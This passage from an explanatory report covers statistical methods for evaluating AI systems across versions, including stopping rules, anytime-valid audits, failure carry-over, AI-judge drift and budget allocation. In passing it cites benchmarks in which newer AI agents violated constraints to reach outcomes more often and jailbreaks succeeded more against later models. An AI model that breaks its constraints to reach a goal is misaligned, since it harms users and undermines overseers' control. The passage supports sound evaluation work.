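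These savings depend heavily on the original plan. Planning ten runs of each task is generous, since repeated runs often add little. In the three settings with continuous scores, optstop would have stopped after 54 to 142 trials, before completing one pass through the 200 tasks. A team that planned one run per task would save much less.

The nine settings also left parts of the tool untested. None had a success rate below 1%, so the safeguard never activated, and the fallback rule wouldn't have stopped any of them at its default values. An analysis of all nine settings together confirmed that stopping early made no practical difference, but a stricter comparison of individual tasks couldn't confirm this in three of them. In a separate simulation of pass-or-fail scores, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

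An evaluator looking for rare failures has to be careful about what counts as a success, because optstop's safeguard applies only to low scores. If acceptable outputs count as successes, a version that fails once in 200 outputs scores 99.5%, and optstop will stop quickly without applying the safeguard. Counting failures as "successes" would fix this. Even then, a 5-point interval is too wide to tell whether a version has a defect that appears in 1% of outputs. The evaluator has to choose the width with the possible loss in mind, because optstop doesn't account for it. AISI suggests trying the tool on completed evaluations first, then in the background, before letting it stop a live run.

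*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ACL conference on language processing, offers a wider choice of stopping rules. An evaluator can stop when a score is precise enough or when more data would add little precision. For a decision, the evaluator can stop once a model has clearly passed or failed a threshold, or once one model is clearly better than another. Other rules allow stopping when two models are practically equivalent or when a worthwhile improvement has become unlikely. None of the rules takes into account how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be.

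Rules for stopping an evaluation early were tested on existing results for 206 models that interpret images and text. Accepting a margin of error of 2.5 points either way cut the evaluation by 80%. Stopping when more data added little cut it by 44% and lost only 0.13 points of precision. Discarding models that scored below 60 and measuring the rest to within 2 points took only 30% of the full data.

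The adaptive method separated 76% of 1,000 pairs of models, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. But part of this advantage must come from using more data on the difficult pairs, since the method could continue through all 14,400 examples when a pair was close. This is sensible, but it increases the cost of testing.

### Why looking early causes false conclusions

Checking the results repeatedly can make a statistical test much less reliable. Suppose a version fails exactly 5% of the time, and the evaluator tests whether its failure rate differs from 5%, using a 5% significance level. A single test after 500 checks will give a false alarm about 5% of the time. If the evaluator instead tests after every 100 of those checks and stops at the first significant result, the false alarm rate rises to about 14%. With 20 tests it reaches about 25%. An evaluator who kept testing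 forever would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

Stopping only when results look significant can lead to false findings, because random variation sometimes makes results look significant for a while. More data would usually correct the mistake, but the evaluator has already stopped collecting it.

Arviv and colleagues address this with the Pocock correction, a method from clinical trials that requires stronger evidence at every look. With five looks, each test has to reach a significance level of about 1.6% to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%. The evaluator has to set the number of looks in advance.

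The calculation with 146 checks needs no such correction, even though the evaluator looks at the results after every check, because the probability of a defect after 146 clean results is the same whether or not the evaluator looked along the way. Pilditch makes a similar argument for optstop's main intervals. But the answer depends on the starting assumptions, and a regulator who doesn't share the evaluator's assumption of a 10% chance that the defect exists may want a guarantee that doesn't rely on it.

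*Anytime-valid* tests give such a guarantee, however often the evaluator looks. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains them through betting. The evaluator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim under test, on terms that would be fair or unfavourable if the claim were true. Someone making such bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. If the evaluator's money does reach $20, they can reject the claim and stop, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. (That limit is for one test. An evaluator who tests many releases will still raise some false alarms.)

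Suppose a developer claims that at most 5% of outputs fail, and the evaluator suspects the true rate is 15%. Each failure multiplies the evaluator's money by 0.15/0.05, or 3. Each acceptable output multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. If 4 of the first 16 outputs fail, the $1 has grown to about $21, and the evaluator can stop. This flexibility requires more evidence, since a test planned from the start for exactly 16 checks would have needed only three failures.

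The same mathematics works when the goal is a precise estimate. *CELEUS* (2026) describes a way to evaluate language models that picks informative samples and stops when the confidence interval is narrow enough. The interval remains valid no matter when sampling stops.

### Audits that can stop at any time

Auditors often choose each case based on what they have just found, which violates the assumptions of ordinary tests even more. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who measured the benefit of repeated runs) presents a method that allows this. The method tests two opposed hypotheses.

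The model's hypothesis is that the system has no weak spot. In the experiments, a weak spot was a group of inputs that made up at least 5% of use and had an accuracy below a chosen threshold. The auditor's hypothesis is that their way of choosing cases will find a weak spot within an agreed number of checks. Rejecting the model's hypothesis shows that the system has a weak spot, while rejecting the auditor's hypothesis means only that the system has passed this audit. If the auditor runs out of checks before rejecting either hypothesis, the audit is inconclusive.

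The auditor can reject the model's hypothesis at any point, but can't meaningfully declare a pass before using the agreed number of checks. Zhou and colleagues prove that any valid test that allowed an early pass would be no more likely to pass a system correctly than to pass it by mistake. This is because an auditor who is still learning where to look might find a weakness on the next check.

One experiment used difficult science questions and a simulated system that had been made worse at chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 checks. Automated auditors that had to find the weakness generally needed more checks, but did much better than auditors that followed a fixed plan. The best method adjusted its bets as results came in and allowed for a slow start. The paper's headline figure of as few as 20 observations therefore applies to favourable cases,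 and an evaluator shouldn't plan on it.

Another experiment used real data from a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The automated auditor wasn't given the categories, but it learned to concentrate on the ones with low agreement.

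Auditors with a poor strategy often passed systems that had a weakness. These passes were statistically correct, because the systems had passed those audits, but a customer could easily take a pass to mean that the system was sound. A pass guarantees that there is no weakness only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find one, and even then only as the number of checks becomes very large. This is the exhausted-method problem again, and anytime-valid statistics don't solve it.

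### How long a good-faith search has to be

The cost of another attempt can also matter in law. Under American discrimination law, a firm may be liable if it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory way of making decisions that would meet its business needs equally well. Retraining a model with different random choices can produce one that is about as accurate but differs in how it treats groups. A firm could therefore keep retraining forever in search of a less discriminatory model, and critics of the duty have asked when it would be allowed to stop.

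Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, study when a firm should stop training new models in search of a less discriminatory one. They measure discrimination by the selection gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the job, loan or home. The firm stops when the expected reduction in the gap from one more model is no greater than the cost of training that model divided by the value of reducing the gap by one unit. This is the c/v rule with a smaller selection gap as the benefit.

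The firm doesn't know the expected reduction, so the method calculates an upper limit. It multiplies the smallest gap found so far, which is the most that another model could remove, by an upper limit on the chance that the next model will be better. After t models, that second limit is

1 − ((t − 1)/0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

and it holds at every stopping point with 95% confidence. After 100 models it is 7.4%. If the smallest gap so far is 5 percentage points, one more model will reduce it by at most 0.37 points on average. A firm that spends $1,000 on each model and values a one-point reduction at $5,000 would continue until this figure fell below 0.2 points. That would take about 205 models if the smallest gap stayed at 5 points.

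The limit is cautious. If the models are independent draws from the same process, the average chance that the 101st is the best so far is about 1%. In experiments on credit, employment and mortgage data, the method usually trained tens of models more than a firm with perfect information would have, and in some cases the excess was larger. After about 60 models, another one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough.

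A firm could show the calculation to a court as evidence of a reasonable search, but the court would still have to decide what a smaller gap is worth. Hays and colleagues find no consistent answer in the law. In 2020 the US housing department said that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", and in 2023 it said that some extra cost was not enough to rule out an alternative. The firm also has an incentive to choose a low value, because it pays for the search while other people get most of the benefit. An outsider can check the firm's choice by working backwards from the point where it stopped to the minimum value it must have placed on a smaller gap, if it was following the rule.

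The certificate covers only repeated training by one fixed process, so it can't rule out that different data or variables would have produced a fairer model. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) had already argued that no purely quantitative definition would be enough, and that the law would have to rely on a standard of "reasonableness".

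## How far findings carry over from one version to the next

Suppose the evaluator ran 500 checks on the first version and found 25 failures, a rate of 5%, and the developer then releases a second version. Some of the evaluator's findings will still apply to the new version, but others may not.

*Correlation across versions* is the degree to which results on one version predict results on the next. To measure it, the evaluator pairs each old result with a new one. If both versions attempt the same items, and each attempt passes or fails, the correlation is

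φ = (b − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two versions' failure rates and b is the share of items that both versions fail. If each version fails 25 of the same 500 items, chance alone would give them one or two failures in common, and φ would be about 0. If they have 15 in common, φ is 0.58. If they have all 25 in common, φ is 1.

An evaluator can pair other things besides items, and people use the same phrase for at least four different relationships.

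| What carries over | What the evaluator pairs | What a high correlation supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate | Old and new rates for several systems | A first guess at the new rate | Assuming the rate hasn't changed |
| Failures on the same items | Both versions' results on each item | A more precise comparison of the two versions | Assuming that old passes still pass |
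| Kinds of failure | How common each kind is in each version | Looking first where the old version was weak | Assuming that no new kind has appeared |
| The test's misses | Whether the test misses each defect in each version | Changing the test | Treating a second clean result as new evidence |

The failure rate, the kind of failure and the specific items that fail may not all carry over from one version to the next. For example, two versions of a customer-service system might each fail 25 of the same 500 requests, always by miscalculating a refund, but have no failed requests in common.

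A high correlation between old and new failure rates doesn't rule out *drift*, a change in the failure rate from one version to the next. If every developer's new model failed exactly twice as often as its old one, the correlation would be perfect.

### Overall failure rates

Newer models tend to be safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that, among 72 models, later ones broke safety rules less often (the rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61). The improvement was consistent for Claude and GPT models but less so for Gemini and Qwen.

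That trend is a poor guide to any single update. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares nine pairs of older and newer models on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model misbehaved less often in five pairs and more often in four. Grok's rate rose by 22.8 percentage points and GPT's by 14.9, both more than chance would easily explain. An evaluator who relied on the old rates would have badly underestimated both. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) also found that one misuse risk rose after two updates to older GPT models.

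The ranking of model families by failure rate may last longer than the rates themselves. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) covers eight releases from four families. Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded more often against the later GPT and Claude models, and less often against the later Pixtral and Qwen models. Even so, Claude models were the least harmful in both rounds of testing and Pixtral models the most. Old failure rates can therefore help an evaluator decide which supplier's model needs the closest attention, but a new estimate is still needed.

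### Failures on the same items

A small change in the overall score can hide much larger changes in both directions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. They counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the move was too large to be explained by chance. The table shows the two successive updates.

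| Update | Tasks | Change in score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

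Between 12% and 24% of questions changed reliably between versions, including in the direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels at random, the same procedure found essentially no changes, so noise doesn't explain the result.

Some of the changes reversed. On the mathematics problems, 23% changed at the first update and 24% at the second, but only 15% differed between GPT-5.4 and Sol. An evaluator shouldn't assume that the effects of successive updates add up.

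These figures probably overstate the change on a typical benchmark. Xu and Wu chose tasks that the models got right only some of the time, and left out well-known benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro because too few of their questions met that condition. All three models also came from one company.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found a similar pattern in small open models by running each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the average score rose by 1.6 points, while 11.0% of questions became reliably better and 10.3% reliably worse. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, 28% of questions got better or worse, though the number that got worse was no more than shuffled labels could produce. Mostly different questions changed for Llama and Qwen (the correlation was 0.11). Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law, so watching one company's updates does little to help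 predict the effects of another's.

Comparing a single run of each version is a poor way to find these changes. For the Llama models, it missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%), and 83 of the 329 questions it flagged as changed (25%) had not reliably changed. Those 83 were only about 5% of all unchanged questions, not the 25% that Cacioli reports.

The newer GPT models gave a similar result. Across all nine comparisons, Xu and Wu found 457 reliable changes. A single run of each model showed a change in the same direction for 207 of them, no change for 232, and a change in the opposite direction for 18. Only about half of the questions that went from right to wrong on single runs had reliably become worse. An evaluator who finds a new failure this way should run the question several more times before reporting that the update broke something.

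Comparing two versions item by item measures the difference between them more precisely when more failures carry over. With 500 items, a 5% failure rate and a correlation (φ) of 0.58 between the two versions' failures, the standard error of the difference falls from about 1.4 percentage points to 0.9. An audit of real use doesn't get this benefit unless the evaluator replays old requests through the new version, because customers rarely send exactly the same request twice.

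Retesting only the old failures saves money, but it will nearly always make an update look like an improvement. In the earlier example, the new version would fail 15 of the 25, and the evaluator might conclude that the developer had cut the failure rate from 5% to 3%. But the new version also fails 10 items that the old one passed, so its failure rate is still 5%.

The evaluator therefore has to recheck some of the old passes as well, but it's hard to know which ones. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a sign that an old pass would become a failure, across six model updates and six benchmarks. The new model's confidence was the best sign on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two models' probabilities was best on harder mathematics and code. Combining signs rarely beat the best single one. Rechecking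 a random sample of old passes is safer unless the evaluator has already tested a sign on similar tasks and updates.

### Kinds of failure

A new version of a model can have the same kinds of failure as an earlier one, even if different prompts trigger them. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, a small study of four generations of Google's Gemma models, Mitra (2026) found that prompts that drew harmful answers from one generation rarely did so from another, but misinformation remained a common problem in the two newest.

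In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced kinds of failure over a longer period. Their system writes questions with checkable answers, both by exploring unfamiliar topics and by varying questions the model has already failed. It then groups failures that seem to share a cause into clusters. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.2, the error rate on these questions fell from 75% to 29%, and the number of clusters fell from 16 to 5. Among small models from the French company Mistral, the error rate fell from 81% to 57%, but the oldest and newest models each had 16 clusters. A falling failure rate is therefore weak evidence that any particular kind of failure has disappeared.

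Some clusters persisted across versions, while others in the newer models covered very narrow subjects. One of GPT-5.2's clusters concerned hyperfine splitting, a topic in magnetic spectroscopy that would almost never appear in a random sample of ordinary requests. The cluster counts are only a rough guide, since there is less to group when a model has fewer failures. The error rates come from questions designed to find weaknesses, so they aren't failure rates in ordinary use.

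Better evidence on safety comes from computer code. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, followed seven model families over three releases each. They had 32 models write 100 programs for each of 119 tasks, then tested whether each program worked and whether it withstood an attack. In every family, the newest flagship model wrote more programs that both worked and were secure than the first one did. The individual weaknesses behaved very differently from one another:

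- Log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records, stayed close to its maximum in every family and release. The programs copied outside text into the log without removing line breaks.
- Cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another person's browser, disappeared from OpenAI's flagship model but stayed at the maximum in Qwen's.
- Integer overflow, an arithmetic error that can corrupt a program, was almost absent from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of any of the newest models.

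One of the weaknesses that returned did so because the newer models wrote more sophisticated programs. For a text-search task, earlier models wrote a plain search. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a more powerful kind of pattern matching, which an attacker can exploit to tie up the computer.

An evaluator can reasonably start with the old version's known weaknesses, but weaknesses that were absent last time still need some checks. It also seems unwise to assume that a correlation from a public benchmark holds for safety. In the code study, some security weaknesses persisted almost completely while the models became better at writing working programs, and others came back after nearly disappearing. Safety failures can be more stable than ordinary errors or less stable, so the evaluator has to measure the kind of failure that matters.

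### Tests that keep missing the same failures

Suppose a version has 100 defects, and a test suite misses 40 of them. A second suite that also misses 40%, independently of the first, will miss 16 of those 40, so the two together miss 16% of the defects. If the evaluator instead reruns the first suite on the next version, and the defects are still there, the suite may well miss the same 40 for the same reasons.

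In general, if each run misses a share m of the defects, the share that gets past both runs is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between the two runs' misses. With m at 40%, the result is 16% when ρ is 0, 28% when it is 0.5, and 40% when it is 1. Five independent suites would miss only about 1% of the defects, but running one suite on five successive versions could still miss 40%.

When a developer fixes the defects that a test suite found, the suite's results improve, but it detects a smaller share of the defects that remain. Suppose a version has 100 defects and the suite detects 60. If the developer fixes those 60 and introduces no others, the next version contains only the 40 that the suite can't detect. The same suite will then give a clean result, and its detection rate will have fallen from 60% to zero.

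The code study contains a real example, if we treat its ordinary functional tests as the evaluator's only suite. Gemini 1.5 Pro's programs passed those tests 69% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's passed 94% of the time. The share that passed but was insecure hardly changed, going from about 31% of all programs to about 28%. If we count a program as faulty when it either doesn't work or isn't secure, these figures imply that the functional tests caught about half of the older model's faulty programs but only about 18% of the newer model's. The newer model had improved mostly at what the functional tests measured, so a larger share of its faults were ones those tests couldn't find.

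An evaluator can see from existing results whether failure rates, failing items or kinds of failure carry over from one version to the next, and can use this to save work. Repeated misses need a different response because a defect missed in both versions is recorded as a pass both times, so the results don't show it. Running the same test again is also less useful, since it tends to miss the same defects.

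To estimate how much a test suite misses, the evaluator needs a different source of evidence on the same version. Suppose a new suite finds 30 defects, and the old suite had caught 18 of them. If the two suites find defects independently, the old suite misses about 40% of all defects. If both tend to find the easy ones, it misses more. User complaints and planted defects can also provide this evidence.

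### When the judge changes too

A change in results may also come from how the evaluator scores them. When Xu and Wu moved from GPT-5.5 to Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points under a looser rule that allowed differences in format. The scoring program was the same for both models, so almost all of the apparent decline came from formatting. The formatting differences could still break software that expects an exact format, but a person reading the answers might not notice them.

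Results are harder to interpret when the judge is a language model that its developer also updates. Suppose the old judge flagged 4% of the old version's outputs, and the new judge flags 6% of the new version's. An evaluator who kept the old outputs can have the new judge score them too. If it flags 5.5% of them, 1.5 points of the increase come from the judge and 0.5 from the system. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops a statistical method for this problem.

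Updating an AI judge can change its scores substantially. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade the same 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes in the study made the judge measurably harsher or more lenient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave scores 125 points higher than Nova Lite. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two classes of equal ability, the second class would have scored much lower because of the switch alone.

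Grading the same 20 essays with both versions of the judge detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays. Correcting the judge's scores against human scores on 100 essays removed the false decline on average, though an individual correction could easily be off by several points. One judge became unavailable partway through the study, so evaluators should keep old outputs and their scores in case they can't run the old judge again.

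Correcting an average can't restore individual judgments. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied models that grade how relevant a passage is to a search query. They counted a regression whenever the older model matched the human grade exactly and the newer one didn't. With a simple prompt, regressions ranged from 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash to 28.0% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini. The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but its agreement figures fit only a share of all grades, which would mean that GPT-5 Mini missed nearly half of the grades GPT-4o Mini got right. Regressions were 5.7% between two versions of Gemini Flash Lite, even though overall agreement with people improved.

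The effect also depends on the prompt. On one of the two sets of queries, the move to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement from 56% to 36% with the simple prompt, but raised it from 39% to 45% with a prompt that split the judgment into separate questions. An evaluator who validated one prompt on the old judge can't assume it will work on the new one. A newer judge may not be better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found one robust improvement between neighbouring sizes of Qwen3 judge, and none between successive releases of the MiniMax judges.

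In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) distinguish three ways an update can change a judge, each needing a different response. If all the scores move up or down together, the evaluator can correct for the shift. If the judge now ranks the outputs differently, no adjustment to the old scores will recover the new ranking, and the evaluator has to score everything again. If the judge has stopped distinguishing good outputs from bad ones, the evaluator shouldn't use it.

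In one study, models scored proposals for machine-learning research. After an update to Mistral Small, 93% of its scores were identical, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. The updated model still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls to the judges, on a fixed set of examples that includes known good and bad ones, are enough to tell which kind of change has happened. The examples should resemble the outputs the evaluator has to judge. The same Mistral update that ruined the scores for research proposals made the judge more lenient on code reviews but left it able to tell good ones from bad.

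## Dividing a fixed budget across versions

An evaluator who has tested the first version of a system can use its failure rate as a reasonable first guess for the second. The new checks then only have to account for what has changed between versions, so the number needed depends on how large that change is.

### Starting from the last estimate

Suppose the evaluator wants to estimate each version's failure rate with a standard error of 1 percentage point. If 5% of outputs fail, the variance of a single check, σ², is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The target variance, V, is 0.01² = 0.0001. The first version therefore needs σ²/V = 475 checks.

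When the second version arrives, the old estimate is a less certain guide, because the failure rate may have moved. If drift averages zero and has variance q, the old estimate predicts the new rate with variance V + q. Statisticians often measure information as 1 divided by the variance, because information from independent sources then adds up. The old estimate supplies 1/(V + q), n new checks supply n/σ², and the evaluator wants a total of 1/V. Solving for n gives

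n = σ²[1/V − 1/(V + q)]

This is a simple case of the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a quantity that changes between measurements. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) describes the filter's general form, which alternates between a "predict" step (here, adding q) and an "update" step (here, adding the new checks).

| Typical drift between versions | First version | Each later version | Four versions |
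|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 475 | 95 | 760 |
| 1 point | 475 | 238 | 1,189 |
| 2 points | 475 | 380 | 1,615 |
| Too large for old results to help | 475 | 475 | 1,900 |

The formula is equivalent to n = (σ²/V) × q/(V + q), so a later version requires the fraction q/(V + q) of a full sample. That is a fifth when drift is half a point and four-fifths when it is 2 points. The new sample's weight in the combined estimate is the same fraction. If the old estimate was 5%, drift is half a point and 7 of the 95 new checks find failures (7.4%), the combined estimate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 7.4%, or about 5.5%.

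Old checks lose value quickly when drift is large. The first version's 475 checks are worth 380 checks on the second version if drift is half a point, but only 95 if it is 2 points. With 2 points of drift, testing the first version more heavily hardly helps, because even a perfect measurement of the old rate would be worth only σ²/q checks on the new version, which is about 119.

### Comparing versions on the same items

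Sometimes the evaluator mainly wants to know whether the new version is worse than the old one. It is then better to give both versions the same items and compare the verdicts item by item. If A and B are the two verdicts on an item, the variance of their difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The last term is the covariance, which grows as the two versions fail on the same items more often. When the versions have the same failure rate and their verdicts have correlation φ, the variance per item is 2σ²(1 − φ).

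| Correlation between verdicts | Standard error of the change, 500 items | Items needed for a standard error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 points | 950 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 points | 665 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 points | 380 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 points | 95 |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls item-by-item comparison a "free" reduction in variance, because even unrelated models tend to get the same questions wrong. Items that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, still need the correction for clustering. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends item-by-item comparison to more than two models, so an evaluator could use it to compare four versions run on the same items.

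In the study of evaluation noise that supplied the HumanEval figures, Wang gives the rule of thumb that on many benchmarks the difference between two models' scores has about the same variance as one model's score. This implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' scores on single runs. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, randomness between runs contributed about six times as much to the standard error as the choice of questions. Averaging over five successive training checkpoints raised the measured difference between the two models from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

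Grading how bad each failure is can reveal changes that pass-or-fail verdicts miss. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, three of the nine newer models caused measurably less severe harm than their predecessors, although the change in how often they misbehaved was within the margin of error.

Repeating the same items is a poor choice for some other purposes. Survey statisticians have long distinguished between these purposes (García-Luengo and Oña-Casado, 2011). Keeping the same sample is best for measuring a change, while drawing a new sample each time is best for measuring a total over several occasions. Replacing only part of the sample is a compromise between the two.

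It is also the best way to estimate the new version's own failure rate when the evaluator makes no assumption about drift. If both versions get samples of the same size, the standard formula for the share of old items to repeat is

√(1 − φ²) / (1 + √(1 − φ²))

With a correlation of 0.6, the evaluator should repeat 44% of the items, which makes 500 checks equivalent to about 556 checks on entirely new items. With a correlation of 0.9, the evaluator should repeat 30%, and the 500 checks are equivalent to about 696. Fewer repeats are needed at higher correlations because each one provides more information about the change. The saving is small at ordinary correlations, so a business that can't easily replay old requests loses little by drawing a fresh sample.

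### Using old results to choose new checks

The drift formula puts the old failure rate directly into the new estimate, so an unrepresentative old rate makes the new estimate wrong. It is safer to use old results only to choose which items to check.

*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) does this with a table showing which questions past models got right. The method uses the table to learn a few hidden traits of each question, such as how much it depends on coding ability. It then tests the new model one question at a time, favouring questions whose result is hard to predict or would reveal most about the model. It corrects the predictions much as prediction-powered inference corrects a judge, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are very poor.

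The method gave confidence intervals as narrow as those from random sampling, with as few as one-fifth of the questions. The intervals are reliable only for fairly large samples. A simple version guaranteed for any sample size would have a margin of plus or minus 1.57 after 1,200 questions, which is useless for a number between 0 and 1. The researchers also had results from more than 4,400 models on a fixed set of questions, whereas an evaluator auditing live requests to the third version of one product has much less data to learn from.

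A single related model still helps somewhat. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used one model's behaviour to decide which of another's outputs experts should label. When a small Qwen model guided the selection for a larger one, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 chosen at random. Across the four benchmarks, the reduction in labels ranged from 15% to 28%.

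### Learning how reliable the labellers are

Past rounds can also be used to estimate the error rates of the people and programs that did the checking. Suppose earlier expert checks show that a cheap labeller catches 50% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good outputs. If it flags 14% of the new version's outputs, that version's failure rate is probably about (14 − 5)/(50 − 5), or 20%.

*HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a two-step method. The first step estimates each labeller's detection power and false alarm rate from past rounds, then finds the failure rate that best explains their verdicts on the new version. This also prevents a misleading comparison when a strict labeller worked on one version and a lenient one on the next. The second step uses information recorded in both rounds that helps predict failure, such as the wording of the prompts, to adjust the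 estimate if the new sample happens to contain harder prompts than the large historical one.

HERO was tested on two versions of a system that generates 3D objects. Both versions worked from the same 532 prompts. Three labellers from a pool of ten cheap ones checked each object for a certain defect, and experts checked a random 10% of the objects. The published figures imply that the new version's true defect rate was 24%. A majority vote of the labellers gave an estimate of 11%, while HERO gave about 29% without using any expert checks of the new version. The typical error was 13.1 percentage points for the majority vote and 8.0 for HERO.

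All of that gain came from reducing bias. HERO's estimates varied more than three times as much as the majority vote's, and the second step cut this variation by only 5% to 10% across the study's two datasets. An error of 8 points is also far larger than a drift of half a point. By the usual formula, about 29 random expert checks of the new version would have given an equally small error, for $1,450 at $50 each. HERO is therefore most useful when no expert is available for the new round, or when a company runs so many rounds that 29 checks per round would be too expensive.

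The method assumes that labellers are as reliable in the new round as in the old one and that their errors are independent, conditional on the correct verdict. Ruan and colleagues consider the first assumption mild. It may be mild for people doing a familiar task, but it could easily fail for a language model that its developer has updated. The second assumption would probably fail for a panel of models.

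### Predicting the scores nobody has measured

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) use old results to avoid running whole benchmarks. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered 23% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Two numbers for each model accounted for most of the pattern in the scores. One is roughly the model's general capability, and the other shows whether it leans towards areas such as coding or areas such as competition mathematics.

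They then predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using only models released earlier and a few scores from each new one. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five, and 2.57 with ten.

The last figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the calculation counts each known score as a prediction with no error. If a model has 30 published scores and the evaluator already knows ten, a third of the errors are automatically zero. The median error over all 30 is then only the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 scores the method had to predict.

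Errors of this size are acceptable for deciding which expensive benchmarks to run. When two models' scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, the predictions put them in the right order 92% of the time. But the errors are much too large for detecting drift of a point or two. Safety may also be harder to predict than most subjects, since a benchmark labelled "Safety" was among the five most weakly tied to general capability. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that a benchmark may still be needed even if its score is predictable, because running it can show where a model fails.

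### Estimating the rate or finding new failures

If results carry over strongly from one version to the next, an evaluator needs few checks to update the estimated failure rate. The new version may still need a lot of testing, because the old tests will probably keep missing the same failures.

Suppose the evaluator has 500 checks for the second version and expects a drift of half a point. Estimating the failure rate takes 95 of them. The evaluator could use the other 405 to check more random requests. Those extra checks would make the estimate more precise than necessary and would have a 33% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 ordinary requests.

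Suppose this failure occurs mainly in long conversations, where it affects 1 output in 50. Checking 100 outputs from long conversations would give an 87% chance of finding it and leave 305 checks for other new kinds of test, such as hostile prompts or another language. The evaluator doesn't know in advance which kind of test will find a failure, so several moderate searches are better than one large one.

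When results carry over weakly from one version to the next, the old failure rate is a poor guide, so the evaluator needs a large random sample just to know how the new version performs. The old tests are also worth rerunning in full, since they may find failures the old version didn't have.

*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on both a fixed set of old cases and a fresh set. That is a sensible minimum, but the fresh set should include situations the evaluator has never tested, not just new examples of familiar ones.

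### Tests for dangerous capabilities

The same choice arises when the evaluator wants to know the most dangerous thing a system can do. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this choice theoretically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangers on a single scale, such as 0 to 10, and use the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. In their model, a test may miss a capability but never detects one the system lacks, so the estimate is a lower limit.

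Each level of danger has a test sensitivity, r, which is the rate at which tests aimed at that level detect a system that has reached it. If the system's true level is above a threshold that the evaluator cares about, the chance of missing this is

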